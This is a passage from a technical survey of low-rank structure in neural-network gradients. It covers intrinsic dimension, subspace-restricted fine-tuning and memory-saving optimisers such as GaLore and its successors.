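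With two labels, the output errors (predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label) all lie on one line. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.7, the error is (−0.3, 0.3) when the first label is correct and (0.3, −0.3) when the second is, so the gradients of the output layer cannot have a higher rank than its input activations. This bound is guaranteed only for the output layer, because in earlier layers the error has passed through computations that differ between examples, which can spread it over many directions. Two labels therefore do not limit the rank of the full gradient matrix.

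Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, prove that the errors of different examples can stay aligned when propagated back one layer. In their two-layer network with a single output, the error at each hidden neuron is the output error times a fixed weight times the slope of the activation function. If the slopes vary little, the hidden-layer errors of all examples are nearly parallel. They prove that the gradient of the first layer over the whole training set is then close to a matrix of rank one or two, assuming Gaussian inputs with one especially strong direction, and numbers of examples, neurons and input dimensions that grow in proportion. The theorem does not cover transformers or networks with many outputs.

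The best evidence that the number of labels matters in deep networks comes from image classifiers. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes, and measured how much of the average gradient over the training set lay in the directions where the loss curves most. Before training, the 20 most curved directions held 20% of the gradient's squared length. After 50 steps, the top ten held 93% and the next ten only 1%. *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces* later reported that the gradient also aligned with as many high-curvature directions as there were classes.

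When Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer relabelled the ten digits as even or odd, the curvature matrix had two large eigenvalues instead of ten. When they randomly shuffled the ten labels, it again had ten. The number of large eigenvalues therefore depended on the labels, not on natural groups in the images.

Their toy model, a single linear layer with identical inputs within each class, helps explain the number. With k classes, the activations span k dimensions and the errors span k − 1, so by the product rule the gradients span at most k(k − 1) directions. For two classes, this limit is 2. They also prove that, in this case, the curvature matrix has rank at most two and the gradient always lies in the span of the matrix's top directions.

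For ten classes, the product rule gives 90 directions, not 10, so the match with the number of classes has to come from training. If the classes are equally common, their inputs are perpendicular and equally long, and the model divides its remaining probability evenly among the wrong classes, then the curvature along ten of the 90 directions is 10p times the curvature along the others, where p is the probability of the correct class. At chance level, p is 0.1 and the curvature is the same along all 90 directions. When p reaches 0.9, the curvature along ten directions is nine times that along the other 80. No theorem guarantees that this match emerges in deep networks.

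These results concern curvature and the average gradient, not the gradients of individual examples, but they are another reason to distrust low-rank results from SST-2. The number of labels is probably not the whole explanation, since Li and colleagues found a similar decay when they fine-tuned DistilGPT-2 to generate text.

In instruction data, each answer token is chosen from the whole vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of tokens or more, rather than from a short list of labels. The model's final matrix converts a hidden state with D coordinates into one logit per token, so the error passed back to the hidden state has at most D dimensions. Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Lost in Backpropagation* that this limit distorts the gradients used in training. Murugan (2026) tested the claim in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* by reducing the error's rank further, but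 did not establish that the limit of D dimensions is harmful.

Either way, D is too large to explain low-rank gradients. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, activations and errors can each have 4,096 dimensions, so the product rule allows 16.8 million directions, as many as the layer has weights. If gradients from instruction data do concentrate in fewer directions, some errors must be much larger or more common than others. Frequent words and repeated phrasing could cause this, but that is also a conjecture.

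### The kernel view of fine-tuning

The argument so far applies to gradients computed at the same weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so gradients that overlap at the start might not overlap later. The kernel view assumes that fine-tuning changes the model too little for this to matter.

Malladi and colleagues define kernel behavior by two conditions on the model's outputs, such as the logits of the label words. The first, linearization, is that each training step changes an output by about the amount calculated from that output's gradient. The second, fixed features, is that the gradients of the outputs stay close to their initial values. The inner products between these gradients form the neural tangent kernel. The gradient of the loss is the output gradient multiplied by the error at the output, so it can shrink as the model learns even if the output gradients barely change.

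Under both conditions, plain gradient descent moves the weights only along the initial output gradients. With two labels and 16 examples of each, the total weight change lies in a subspace of at most 32 dimensions, in a model with more than 100 million weights. However, this limit grows with the number of examples, so 200,000 examples would allow 200,000 dimensions. The kernel view can explain why gradients stay in the same subspace during fine-tuning, but not why that subspace should be small.

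Malladi and colleagues prove that both conditions hold for very wide models if the task is "natural" for the pretrained model. A task is natural if the error at the output before any fine-tuning shrinks to zero as the width grows, so a wide enough model already solves the task from the prompt. A task with a new, randomly initialised classification layer is not natural in this sense. This may help to explain why, in Li and colleagues' experiments, directions from an earlier run worked reliably with a template but not with a new layer.

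They also tested the conditions on RoBERTa-base with 14 classification tasks, using 16 or 64 examples per label. Eight tasks consistently met the conditions, including SST-2, where a classifier based on the kernel reached 88.3% accuracy with 16 examples per label, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning. On TREC, which has six types of question and a prompt that adds little more than a colon, the kernel classifier reached 56.0%, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning.

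The test for fixed features was loose. It allowed an average relative change in the kernel of up to 2, so a kernel whose entries had all doubled would have passed. On MNLI and SNLI, two tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, every run with plain gradient descent and 64 examples per label passed this test but failed the one for linearization. If the output gradients had stayed constant throughout training, linearization would have followed.

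More recent theory extends the kernel view but still requires strong conditions. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable in networks with pretrained transformer decoders if they are wide enough. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) limits the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation by adding a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, and linearization does not always appear without it, according to the paper. In Malladi and colleagues' experiments on AG News, a dataset of news articles on four topics, the kernel classifier nearly matched fine-tuning with Adam, but the learning rate that gave the best fine-tuned accuracy was large enough to break the linear approximation.

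## Experiments that confine training to a subspace

The kernel view implies that fine-tuning moves the weights in a limited set of directions. Researchers can test this by restricting the directions in which the weights can move and checking whether the model still learns. In some experiments, they choose a subspace in advance and let the weights move only within it. In others, the optimiser computes its usual update at each step, and they then delete the part that lies inside or outside a chosen subspace.

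Experiments that fix the subspace before training have succeeded with as few as 13 trained numbers in a model of seven billion parameters. In experiments that edit each update, small networks stopped learning when the updates kept only the directions that hold most of the gradient. These findings are compatible because they concern different subspaces.

### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained models in random subspaces. They wrote a model's D weights as

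θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ holds the pretrained weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that starts at zero. Training changes only z, so the weights can move in just d directions, and the task plays no part in choosing them. For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, an ordinary random matrix with 1,000 columns would take 1.42 terabytes. They used a structured one, the Fastfood transform, which a computer can apply without storing every entry.

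The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which the restricted model reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. On MRPC, a set of about 3,700 sentence pairs that the model classifies as paraphrases or not, RoBERTa-Large needed 207 trained parameters with a trainable scale for each layer and 322 without the scales. On QQP, a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions, it needed 774 either way.

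BERT-Base, an older, smaller and weaker model, needed more numbers, 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell as pretraining went on. Across existing models, larger ones tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, although their pretraining also differed.

The 90% criterion is lenient on a task like MRPC, where a model that always answers "paraphrase" already scores 68.4%. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (Zhang, Liu and Shao, 2023) reports 89.3% for full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base, which would put the threshold at 80.4%. A model can reach that threshold with a little over half of the improvement that full fine-tuning makes over always answering "paraphrase" (12 of 21 points).

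Training in a random subspace can also reach a low loss when the subspace contains almost none of the gradient. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, all starting at zero, and its loss is half the sum of (θᵢ − 1)² over the first ten. The other 990 weights have no effect. A random ten-dimensional subspace almost certainly contains a point with zero loss, because ten free numbers can satisfy ten equations. But the gradient's projection onto that subspace has, on average, only 10/1,000, or 1%, of the gradient's squared length. The solution in the subspace is also typically tens of times farther from the start than the nearest solution in the full space. Low intrinsic dimension is therefore evidence that good solutions are plentiful, but it does not show that the gradient lies in the subspace used to find them.

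### Directions from an earlier run

Zhang and colleagues looked for better directions than random ones. They fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on eight language-understanding tasks in the GLUE benchmark, saved the weights after every epoch, and computed the main directions of this path separately for each of the model's 12 layers. They then retrained from the pretrained weights, letting each layer move in only 32 of these directions, or 64 for the largest task.

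| Directions allowed in each layer | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| All (full fine-tuning) | 85.43 |
| 32, from a full run on the same task | 84.40 |
| 32, random | 71.13 |
| None | 57.04 |
| 7, from the other seven tasks | 75.57 |
| 8, random | 59.96 |

The subspace in the second row came from a run that had already solved the task, so it contains the fully fine-tuned weights, or nearly does. This makes the result less surprising. The experiment shows that training can find a solution again when the search is narrow enough, but not that anyone could have identified those 32 directions in advance.

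The seven directions from other tasks are a better test, because the target task had no influence on them. They beat eight random directions by almost 16 points, which suggests that different tasks share useful directions, but they fell almost 10 points short of full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also left the embedding and classification layers fully trainable in these runs, which added tens of millions of trained parameters.

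### Thirteen trained numbers

The most extreme result comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, truncated to its two largest singular values, and each Pᵢ is a fixed random 2×2 matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share. The weight update is linear in these numbers, so training only 13 of them for the whole model confines its update to a 13-dimensional subspace.

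Morris and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is correct. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

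They explain this gap by arguing that a reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, all of it relevant to the task, whereas a written solution also contains wording that the model has to learn. If so, the result provides little evidence about supervised fine-tuning, where they found that updates had to be 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

The size of the gain also depends on the evaluation. In a second set of experiments, which used harder training problems and a different set-up, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training. Training thirteen numbers raised this to 91.8%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 91.7%. The gain was 15 points in the first set-up but under 4 in the second, which suggests that much of the larger gain may come from how the model responds to the prompt or presents its answer.

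The model averaged 40.3 on six mathematics benchmarks before fine-tuning, 50.1 after training 13 parameters, 53.2 after training 196, and 55.2 after full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters thus recovered about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. Llama models responded less. On GSM8K, they barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and reached 85% with about 500. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They also suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs, and that training mainly changes its style, for instance by making its solutions longer.

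### Random changes to every weight

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, used neither a subspace nor gradients. They added random noise to every weight of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often this raised the score on a task by at least a given margin. They counted gains of several percentage points, and these became more common as models grew. Smaller gains would be less surprising. When the change to the weights is very small and the loss is smooth, about half of all random directions help, because reversing a harmful change makes it a helpful one.

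They then used this to build a training method called RandOpt. It tries many random changes (5,000 in one experiment), keeps the 50 that score best on the training examples, and takes a majority vote among the resulting models. On models with up to eight billion parameters, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same amount of training compute. Because of the vote, each answer takes 50 times as much compute. Part of the improvement came from better formatting.

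If good settings are this common near the pretrained weights, even an arbitrary subspace with a few dozen dimensions may contain some. This would explain why both Aghajanyan and Morris found that larger models need fewer trained numbers, without assuming that their gradients are more concentrated. However, the helpful changes were mostly specialised to one task and often hurt others.

### Removing the steepest directions

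None of these experiments used the dominant subspace, the span of the few directions in which the loss curves most. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer had suggested that learning may happen in this subspace, because the gradient mostly lies in it. Song, Ahn and Yun tested this suggestion in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?* (ICLR 2025).

They trained small classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small batch of examples. Once the part of the gradient inside the dominant subspace was about 95% as long as the whole gradient, they continued the run in three ways. Ordinary SGD applied the full update, Dom-SGD kept only the part inside the dominant subspace, and Bulk-SGD kept only the part outside it. The dominant subspace had one direction per class, and they recomputed it at every step.

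| Network | Training data | Dominant directions | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers of width 200 | 5,000 MNIST digits | 10 | 0.01 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers of width 32 | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 0.001 |
| Transformer, 2 layers of width 64 | 1,000 SST-2 sentences | 2 | 0.001 |

For all three, the training loss stopped falling under Dom-SGD and then crept upwards. Under Bulk-SGD it fell as fast as under ordinary SGD, even though Bulk-SGD discards the part of the gradient with 95% of its length, or about 90% of its squared length. The loss did not stall because the networks were close to finished, since training accuracy at the switch was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer.

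Song and colleagues also projected the updates of full-batch gradient descent with a large learning rate, sharpness-aware minimisation (a method that seeks flat regions of the loss), SGD with momentum, and Adam. As with Dom-SGD, the loss stopped falling each time. They ran further tests with cross-entropy loss and two standard image architectures, VGG11 and ResNet8. None of the networks was a large language model, and none started from pretrained weights.

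For momentum and Adam, they also measured an effective learning rate in each subspace, which is the distance an update moves along the gradient in that subspace, divided by the gradient's length. Plain full-batch gradient descent on the small transformer had a rate of 0.01 in both subspaces. Adding momentum gave 0.007 in the dominant subspace and 0.083 in the bulk, and Adam with momentum gave 0.0004 and 2.66. Training was faster when the bulk rate was higher, which suggests that these optimisers work well partly because they take longer steps in the flatter directions.

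Song and colleagues found that, at small learning rates, sampling noise causes the gradient to align with the dominant subspace. When they switched from small batches to the full training set, the alignment disappeared almost immediately, and it returned when they switched back. Yet small-batch and full-batch training followed nearly the same path through weight space.

### A steep direction and a shallow one

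A loss with only two weights is enough to show how this can happen. Song and colleagues use

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²),

which is a thousand times more curved along x than along y. They treat it as the average of two training examples, with losses L + 100xy and L − 100xy.

With a learning rate of 0.0001, full-batch gradient descent multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999 at each step. After 100 steps x is nearly zero, while y takes about 6,900 steps to halve. So for most of the run, the weights move slowly along the shallow direction, and the gradient also points along it.

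SGD picks one of the two examples at random, which adds a push of 0.01y to x in one direction or the other. These pushes keep x bouncing around zero. At the point x = 0.01, y = 0.5, the two directions compare as follows:

| | Steep direction (x) | Shallow direction (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 | 0.5 |
| Share of the gradient's squared length | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| Contribution to the loss | 0.05 (29%) | 0.125 (71%) |

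The steep direction holds almost all of the gradient but less than a third of the loss. If SGD can change only x, the next step takes x to either 0.004 or 0.014, and the steep part of the loss then averages 0.053, slightly more than before. If SGD can change only y, the shallow part falls by only about 0.000025 on average, but it keeps falling with further steps, whereas x keeps bouncing.

A large enough learning rate causes bouncing even without noise. At 0.0019, full-batch gradient descent multiplies x by −0.9 at every step, so the weight keeps jumping across the valley. At 0.002, it would jump forever without getting closer to the bottom. In real networks trained with large steps, the highest curvature tends to rise until it reaches 2 divided by the learning rate, the point at which the jumps stop shrinking. The gradient then aligns with the dominant subspace even without sampling noise.

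The example explains the failure of Dom-SGD better than the success of Bulk-SGD. Bulk-SGD removes the steep part of every update, so x keeps the value it had at the switch, and the loss in this example could never fall below 0.05. The loss of the real networks showed no such lower limit during the runs.

### Step size and sharpness

Two lines of work from 2026 respond to these results. One asks when steps in the dominant subspace fail. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, which shares an author with the ICLR paper, derives the exact condition for quadratic losses. For a single direction with curvature λ, distance c from the minimum and gradient noise of variance κ², a step lowers the expected loss only if the learning rate is below

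2λc² ÷ (λ²c² + κ²).

At the point in the table, the noise has a variance of 2,500 along x and 1 along y. This puts the learning-rate limit at about 0.00008 for the steep direction and 0.4 for the shallow one. The learning rate of 0.0001 lies between these limits, so steps along the steep direction raise the loss on average, while steps along the shallow direction lower it. The paper proves that a range of learning rates with this effect exists whenever the curvatures differ enough, unless the alignment is almost perfect.

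A smaller learning rate would therefore let the steep steps make progress, but not for long, because they can remove only 0.05 of the loss. The theory also assumes that training has not yet converged. The paper's experiments simulate quadratic losses with 500 weights, so they support the explanation but do not show that it holds in a neural network.

The other response, *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* (2026), argues that the dominant subspace is useful for explaining sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. Sharpness limits how large a learning rate can be before training becomes unstable. Song and colleagues had noticed that Dom-SGD lowers sharpness, while Bulk-SGD raises it faster than ordinary SGD does. The 2026 paper calculates how fluctuations in the steep directions push the weights towards flatter regions. Adding this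 push to full-batch gradient descent made its sharpness develop more like that of SGD.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion. Its formula predicts that SGD settles at a lower sharpness than full-batch training, and that the gap is proportional to the variance of the batch gradient along the steepest direction. In theory, this variance halves when the batch size doubles, which gives a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −1.21, so the variance fell somewhat faster than predicted.

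Steps in the dominant subspace may thus keep training stable even though they do little to lower the loss. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) used Bulk-SGD from the first step on a subset of CIFAR-10. Bulk-SGD often matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SGD but frequently diverged at larger learning rates. *BSFA* (2025) rescaled the two parts of the update separately and found that training speed depended markedly on the size of the bulk part but hardly at all on the size of the dominant part. The original finding also holds for Local SGD, in which several machines train separately and periodically average their weights. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found that training continued normally without the dominant part of the averaged update, but not with that part alone.

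### How both results can hold

In the two-weight example, nearly all of the learning can happen in one dimension if that dimension is the shallow direction, y. The path of the weights runs along y after the first 100 steps, while the main direction of both the curvature and the SGD gradient is the steep one. Song and colleagues make this point about an earlier study that trained ResNet8 on CIFAR-10 in 15 dimensions without losing accuracy. That study took its dimensions from the path of the weights, not from the curvature.

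Zhang and colleagues also took their directions from the path of the weights. They cite the gradient's alignment with the dominant subspace as a sign that this path is low-dimensional. The two-weight example shows that this inference fails, because the gradient can align with one direction while the weights move along another. Their experiments don't depend on the inference.

A random subspace lies nearly all in the bulk, which contains every direction outside the dominant subspace. In RoBERTa-Large, a random direction has, on average, only two parts in 355 million of its squared length in a two-dimensional dominant subspace. When Aghajanyan and colleagues trained 207 numbers, they were therefore in effect training in a small part of the bulk. Learning can happen in the bulk and still need few dimensions, because only a few of the bulk's directions may matter for a given task.

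*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses "bulk" in a different sense from Song and colleagues, so its results can seem to contradict theirs. The paper studies how a network's final weights depend on its initial ones, and its bulk consists of directions in which a change to the initial weights passes through training almost unaltered. Training restricted to this bulk failed unless the subspace had about 4,000 dimensions, while about 300 dimensions from another part of the space were enough. Training has little effect along the directions in this bulk, whereas Song and colleagues' bulk includes the directions in which the loss falls.

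The experiment by Li and colleagues on private fine-tuning is harder to reconcile with these results, because they kept the leading directions of the gradient and DistilRoBERTa still regained its accuracy on SST-2. But they kept 100 directions for a task with two classes. If the dominant subspace has two dimensions, as it did for the small transformer, the other 98 are available for shallower directions. They also took their directions from a whole training run, including the early steps in which most of the learning happened. *GaLore* likewise keeps many leading directions for each layer, which can include shallow ones. In the two-weight example, training works with both directions but not with the leading one alone.

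The share of the gradient's energy is therefore a risky way to decide how many directions to keep. At the point in the table, summarizing the gradient with one number would preserve 99.75% of its energy but omit the direction that accounts for 71% of the loss. How serious this problem is for language models remains unknown, because Song and colleagues tested only small networks trained from scratch. Repeating their test while fine-tuning a language model would require finding the directions in which the loss curves most at every step. This takes a lot of computation for a model with billions of weights, but a test on a model of RoBERTa's size would still be informative.

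## Saving memory and communication during training

Some training methods save memory by keeping only the leading directions of each gradient. They treat each weight matrix separately and use its gradient for a whole batch, taken as a matrix of the same shape. They require only that this gradient have a few large singular values, so the gradients of different examples need not overlap.

The memory problem comes mostly from the optimiser. For every weight, Adam stores a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step size. Zhao and colleagues estimate that pretraining a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model takes at least 58 GB, including 14 GB for the weights and 42 GB for the gradient and Adam's averages.

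### GaLore step by step

GaLore, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the two averages in a smaller space. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns (m ≤ n) and a batch gradient G, it works as follows:

1. Every T steps, compute the singular value decomposition of G and put the first r left singular vectors into a matrix P, with m rows and r columns.
2. At every step, project the gradient to R = PᵀG, which has r rows and n columns.
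3. Update Adam's two averages using R instead of G, and compute Adam's step N, which has the same shape as R.
4. Map the step back to full size and subtract ηαPN from W, where η is the learning rate and α a fixed scale.

Between refreshes of P, the layer's weights can move only along the columns of P. Unlike LoRA, GaLore changes W itself. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, therefore classifies GaLore as a way to save training memory, not as a change to the model.

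For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and r = 128, the three methods store the following in addition to W:

| Method | Numbers stored | Size at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 = 33.6 million | 67 MB |
| LoRA with Adam | 6 × 4,096 × 128 = 3.1 million | 6.3 MB |
| GaLore with Adam | 3 × 4,096 × 128 = 1.6 million | 3.1 MB |

GaLore stores P and two averages, each with 4,096 × 128 entries, which cuts the optimiser's memory by a factor of 21. W takes 34 MB with or without GaLore, so the total falls from 101 MB to 37 MB. LoRA stores two small matrices and two averages for each matrix.

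These figures leave out the gradient, which takes another 34 MB and has to exist in full before GaLore can project it. Zhao and colleagues limit this memory use by updating each layer as soon as its gradient is ready and then deleting the gradient. Their seven-billion-parameter run needed 24.5 GB less than 8-bit Adam, which stores its averages at lower precision. Updating layer by layer, which doesn't depend on low rank, saved 13.5 GB of this, and projection saved 9.6 GB.

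That run also used r = 1,024, a quarter of the layer width. After 19.7 billion tokens, GaLore reached a perplexity of 14.65, compared with 14.61 for 8-bit Adam. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning needed far fewer directions. With r = 4, RoBERTa-Base averaged 85.89 on GLUE, compared with 86.28 for full fine-tuning and 85.61 for LoRA at the same rank.

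*GaLore 2* (Su, Gu and colleagues, 2025) extended the pretraining comparison to 500 billion tokens, again with r = 1,024. GaLore did worse than 8-bit Adam for the first 150 billion tokens, then did better for a while, and the two finished with similar validation losses. Su and colleagues also replaced the exact decomposition, which took up to 20 minutes per refresh, with a randomised approximation that was up to 15 times faster and just as accurate. The memory saving can be modest. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model split across two GPUs, GaLore used 72.8 GB per GPU, compared with 77.6 GB for ordinary AdamW.

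### The argument that gradients lose rank

Zhao and colleagues prove that a layer's gradient becomes low-rank if it has the form

G = average over i of (Aᵢ − BᵢWCᵢ),

where G is the negative gradient and Bᵢ and Cᵢ have no negative eigenvalues. They derive this form for a family of networks that includes deep ReLU networks, with either squared error or a cross-entropy loss with small logits. The lemma also assumes plain gradient descent and matrices Aᵢ, Bᵢ and Cᵢ that stay constant after some point in training.

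Under these assumptions, a step W + ηG changes the gradient to

G − η × average of (BᵢGCᵢ).

This update multiplies the gradient's component along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. As in the two-weight example without noise, the components in steep directions vanish first, and eventually only those in the flattest directions remain.

The remaining part need not have low rank. In one general case, the paper's upper bound on its stable rank is half the layer width, or 2,048 for a layer of width 4,096. The bound falls to one if there is a single flattest direction and that direction is a rank-one matrix. The lemma therefore gives no reason to expect 128 directions to be enough.

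The lemma also predicts that the gradient will end up in the flattest directions, whereas Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer found it in the steepest. Sampling noise, which the lemma ignores, could explain the difference. This matters for GaLore because the paper's convergence theorem implies that projecting onto steep directions makes training faster. Those directions are hard to compute, so GaLore uses the gradient's top singular vectors instead, but according to the paper's own lemma, these vectors should turn towards flat directions as training proceeds.

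The convergence theorem also assumes that P never changes, and it shows only that the projected gradient R shrinks to zero. The part of the gradient outside the subspace could stay large.

### When noise dominates the top directions

He, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Subspace Optimization for Large Language Models with Convergence Guarantees*, construct a problem on which they prove GaLore never gets close to a minimum, however often it refreshes the subspace and whatever optimiser it uses inside it. Their proof covers every rank below full rank.

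A two-by-two weight matrix shows how GaLore can discard the true gradient. Suppose the true gradient has a single non-zero entry, 0.5 in the top left, and sampling adds either +1 or −1 to the bottom-right entry with equal probability. With r = 1, GaLore keeps only the direction with the larger singular value, which is the noisy one at every refresh. The projection removes the first row of the gradient, so the top-left weight never changes.

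Early in training, the true gradient is usually large, and the top singular vectors capture it well. As the model approaches a minimum, the true gradient shrinks but the noise doesn't, so the top singular vectors may eventually capture little except noise.

Using a larger batch reduces the noise. In the small problem, averaging 16 examples lowers the typical noise from 1 to 0.25, and the decomposition then usually picks the right direction. But the batch has to keep growing as the true gradient shrinks further. He et al. prove that GaLore converges if the batch size grows with the square root of the number of steps, although only the decomposition needs the large batch. GaLore also converges if there is no noise or if the noise is spread evenly over all directions. He et al. consider none of these conditions realistic for language models.

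Their alternative, GoLore, chooses P at random at each refresh. In the small problem, a random direction captures half of the true gradient on average, so the top-left weight keeps moving towards its best value. GoLore provably converges with a fixed batch size, at the same rate in the number of steps as ordinary training with momentum. Since singular vectors work better early in training, He and colleagues recommend starting with GaLore and switching to GoLore near the end.

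For RoBERTa-Base fine-tuned with r = 4, switching for the last 20% of training raised the average GLUE score from 85.77 to 86.03, compared with 86.15 for full fine-tuning. For OPT-13B fine-tuned on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, switching for the last 30% raised accuracy from 79.8% to 82.0%. The GLUE gain is small, so the failure in the proof may have little effect on short fine-tuning runs.

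### Restoring what the projection discards

*Fira* (2024) gives a reason besides noise to look outside the subspace, arguing that GaLore performs worse than full training because it loses all the gradient information there. Refreshing the subspace also causes a problem inside it. Adam's averages for the first row of R describe movement along the first column of P. A refresh may change that column's direction, but GaLore keeps the old averages.

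Rajabi, Nonta and Rambhatla (2025), in *SubTrack++*, address both problems and also make the refresh cheaper. Their method does the following:

- It rotates the existing subspace slightly towards the part of the gradient it missed, without computing a new decomposition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer with r = 128, the number of operations grows about 32 times more slowly, ignoring constant factors.
- It converts Adam's averages to the new coordinates after each rotation.
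- It adds the discarded part of the gradient back to the update, scaled by how much Adam enlarged or shrank the part it kept.

Rajabi and colleagues pretrained LLaMA-style models for 10,000 steps. At one billion parameters, full training reached a loss of 4.61, compared with 6.53 for GaLore and 4.51 for SubTrack++. At seven billion, full training reached 4.30, GaLore 5.55 and SubTrack++ 4.62. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, training with SubTrack++ took up to 65% less time than with LDAdam, the best-performing competitor, which updates its subspace at every step.

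In an ablation on the one-billion-parameter model, rotating the subspace without the other changes gave a loss of 6.53, the same as GaLore, so a better way of following the top directions did not help on its own. Converting Adam's averages alone lowered the loss to 5.43, adding back the discarded gradient alone lowered it to 5.28, and doing both lowered it to 4.51. Following the top directions better may still matter in combination with these changes, because *Fira*, which pairs GaLore's decomposition with a similar correction for the discarded gradient, had a loss of 6.31.

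These results conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that GaLore nearly matched full training at one billion parameters. Their losses, converted from perplexity, were 2.750 for GaLore and 2.745 for full training, also with r = 512. The models in the SubTrack++ comparison were trained much less. Even with full training, the one-billion-parameter model had a higher loss (4.61) than the 350-million-parameter model (3.40). GaLore may start slowly, as it did in the 500-billion-token run, or the learning rates may have suited it less well.

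For fine-tuning, *Parameter-Efficient Subspace Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Lou, Ye and Chen, 2026) combines the idea with LoRA. Its main method, PESO-LoRA-R, periodically merges the LoRA matrices into W and restarts them from the top singular directions of the current full gradient. With Llama-3.1-8B and rank 8, it scored 77.8% on GSM8K, compared with 70.6% for ordinary LoRA. LoRA-One, which uses the gradient's singular directions only at the start, scored 77.7%, so nearly all of that gain is available without refreshing the subspace. The refreshes may have helped more on HumanEval, where LoRA scored 42.5%, LoRA-One 45.3% and PESO-LoRA-R 47.2%.

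Lou and colleagues prove that their method converges, but they assume that noise biases the chosen subspace only negligibly. They note that this assumption holds for large batches. It excludes the case where He and colleagues showed that GaLore fails.

### Sending gradients between machines

When several machines train copies of one model, they must combine their gradients, and a slow network can make this the slowest part of training. PowerSGD, a common low-rank method, approximates each gradient matrix by the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, and sends only those two matrices. At rank 128, this shrinks a 4,096 by 4,096 gradient from 16.8 million numbers to about one million.

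*Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* tests this over links of 200 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a home internet connection. When fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B, combining 64-fold PowerSGD compression with less frequent synchronisation between machines cut gradient traffic 640-fold. Throughput rose from 1,100 to 3,600 tokens per second. Scores fell slightly on all 14 tasks, with accuracy on GSM8K, for example, falling from 37.8% to 36.5%.

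Throughput rose no further because the model's layers were also split between machines, which had to exchange activations. Randomly dropping 95% of the activations as well, and using occasional accurate gradients to correct the resulting errors, raised throughput to 46,500 tokens per second. Most of the 40-fold speed-up therefore depends on dropping activations, which does not rely on low-rank gradients. The authors limit their method to fine-tuning.

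Low-rank gradient compression can also work in pretraining. Yi, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-driven Dynamic Gradient Compression for Efficient LLM Training*, trained GPT-2-style models with 2.5 and 12.1 billion parameters and adjusted the compression rank during training. Their method cut communication delays by up to 46% and training time by up to 16% compared with existing systems, with similar model quality. They sent uncompressed gradients for at least the first 10% of training, because early compression can do lasting harm.

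Their method lowers the rank as the entropy of the individual gradient values falls. This is different from the entropy effective rank, and a fall in it does not by itself show that the gradient has become more concentrated in a few directions. Halving every entry of a gradient lowers the entropy by ln 2, or about 0.69, without changing the relative sizes of the singular values. The method still reduces the rank in this case because it allows a fixed absolute error, so it can drop a larger share of a smaller gradient. The formula that sets the rank also assumes that the gradient's entries are random and independent, and such a gradient has no low-rank structure.

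### Random subspaces as a control

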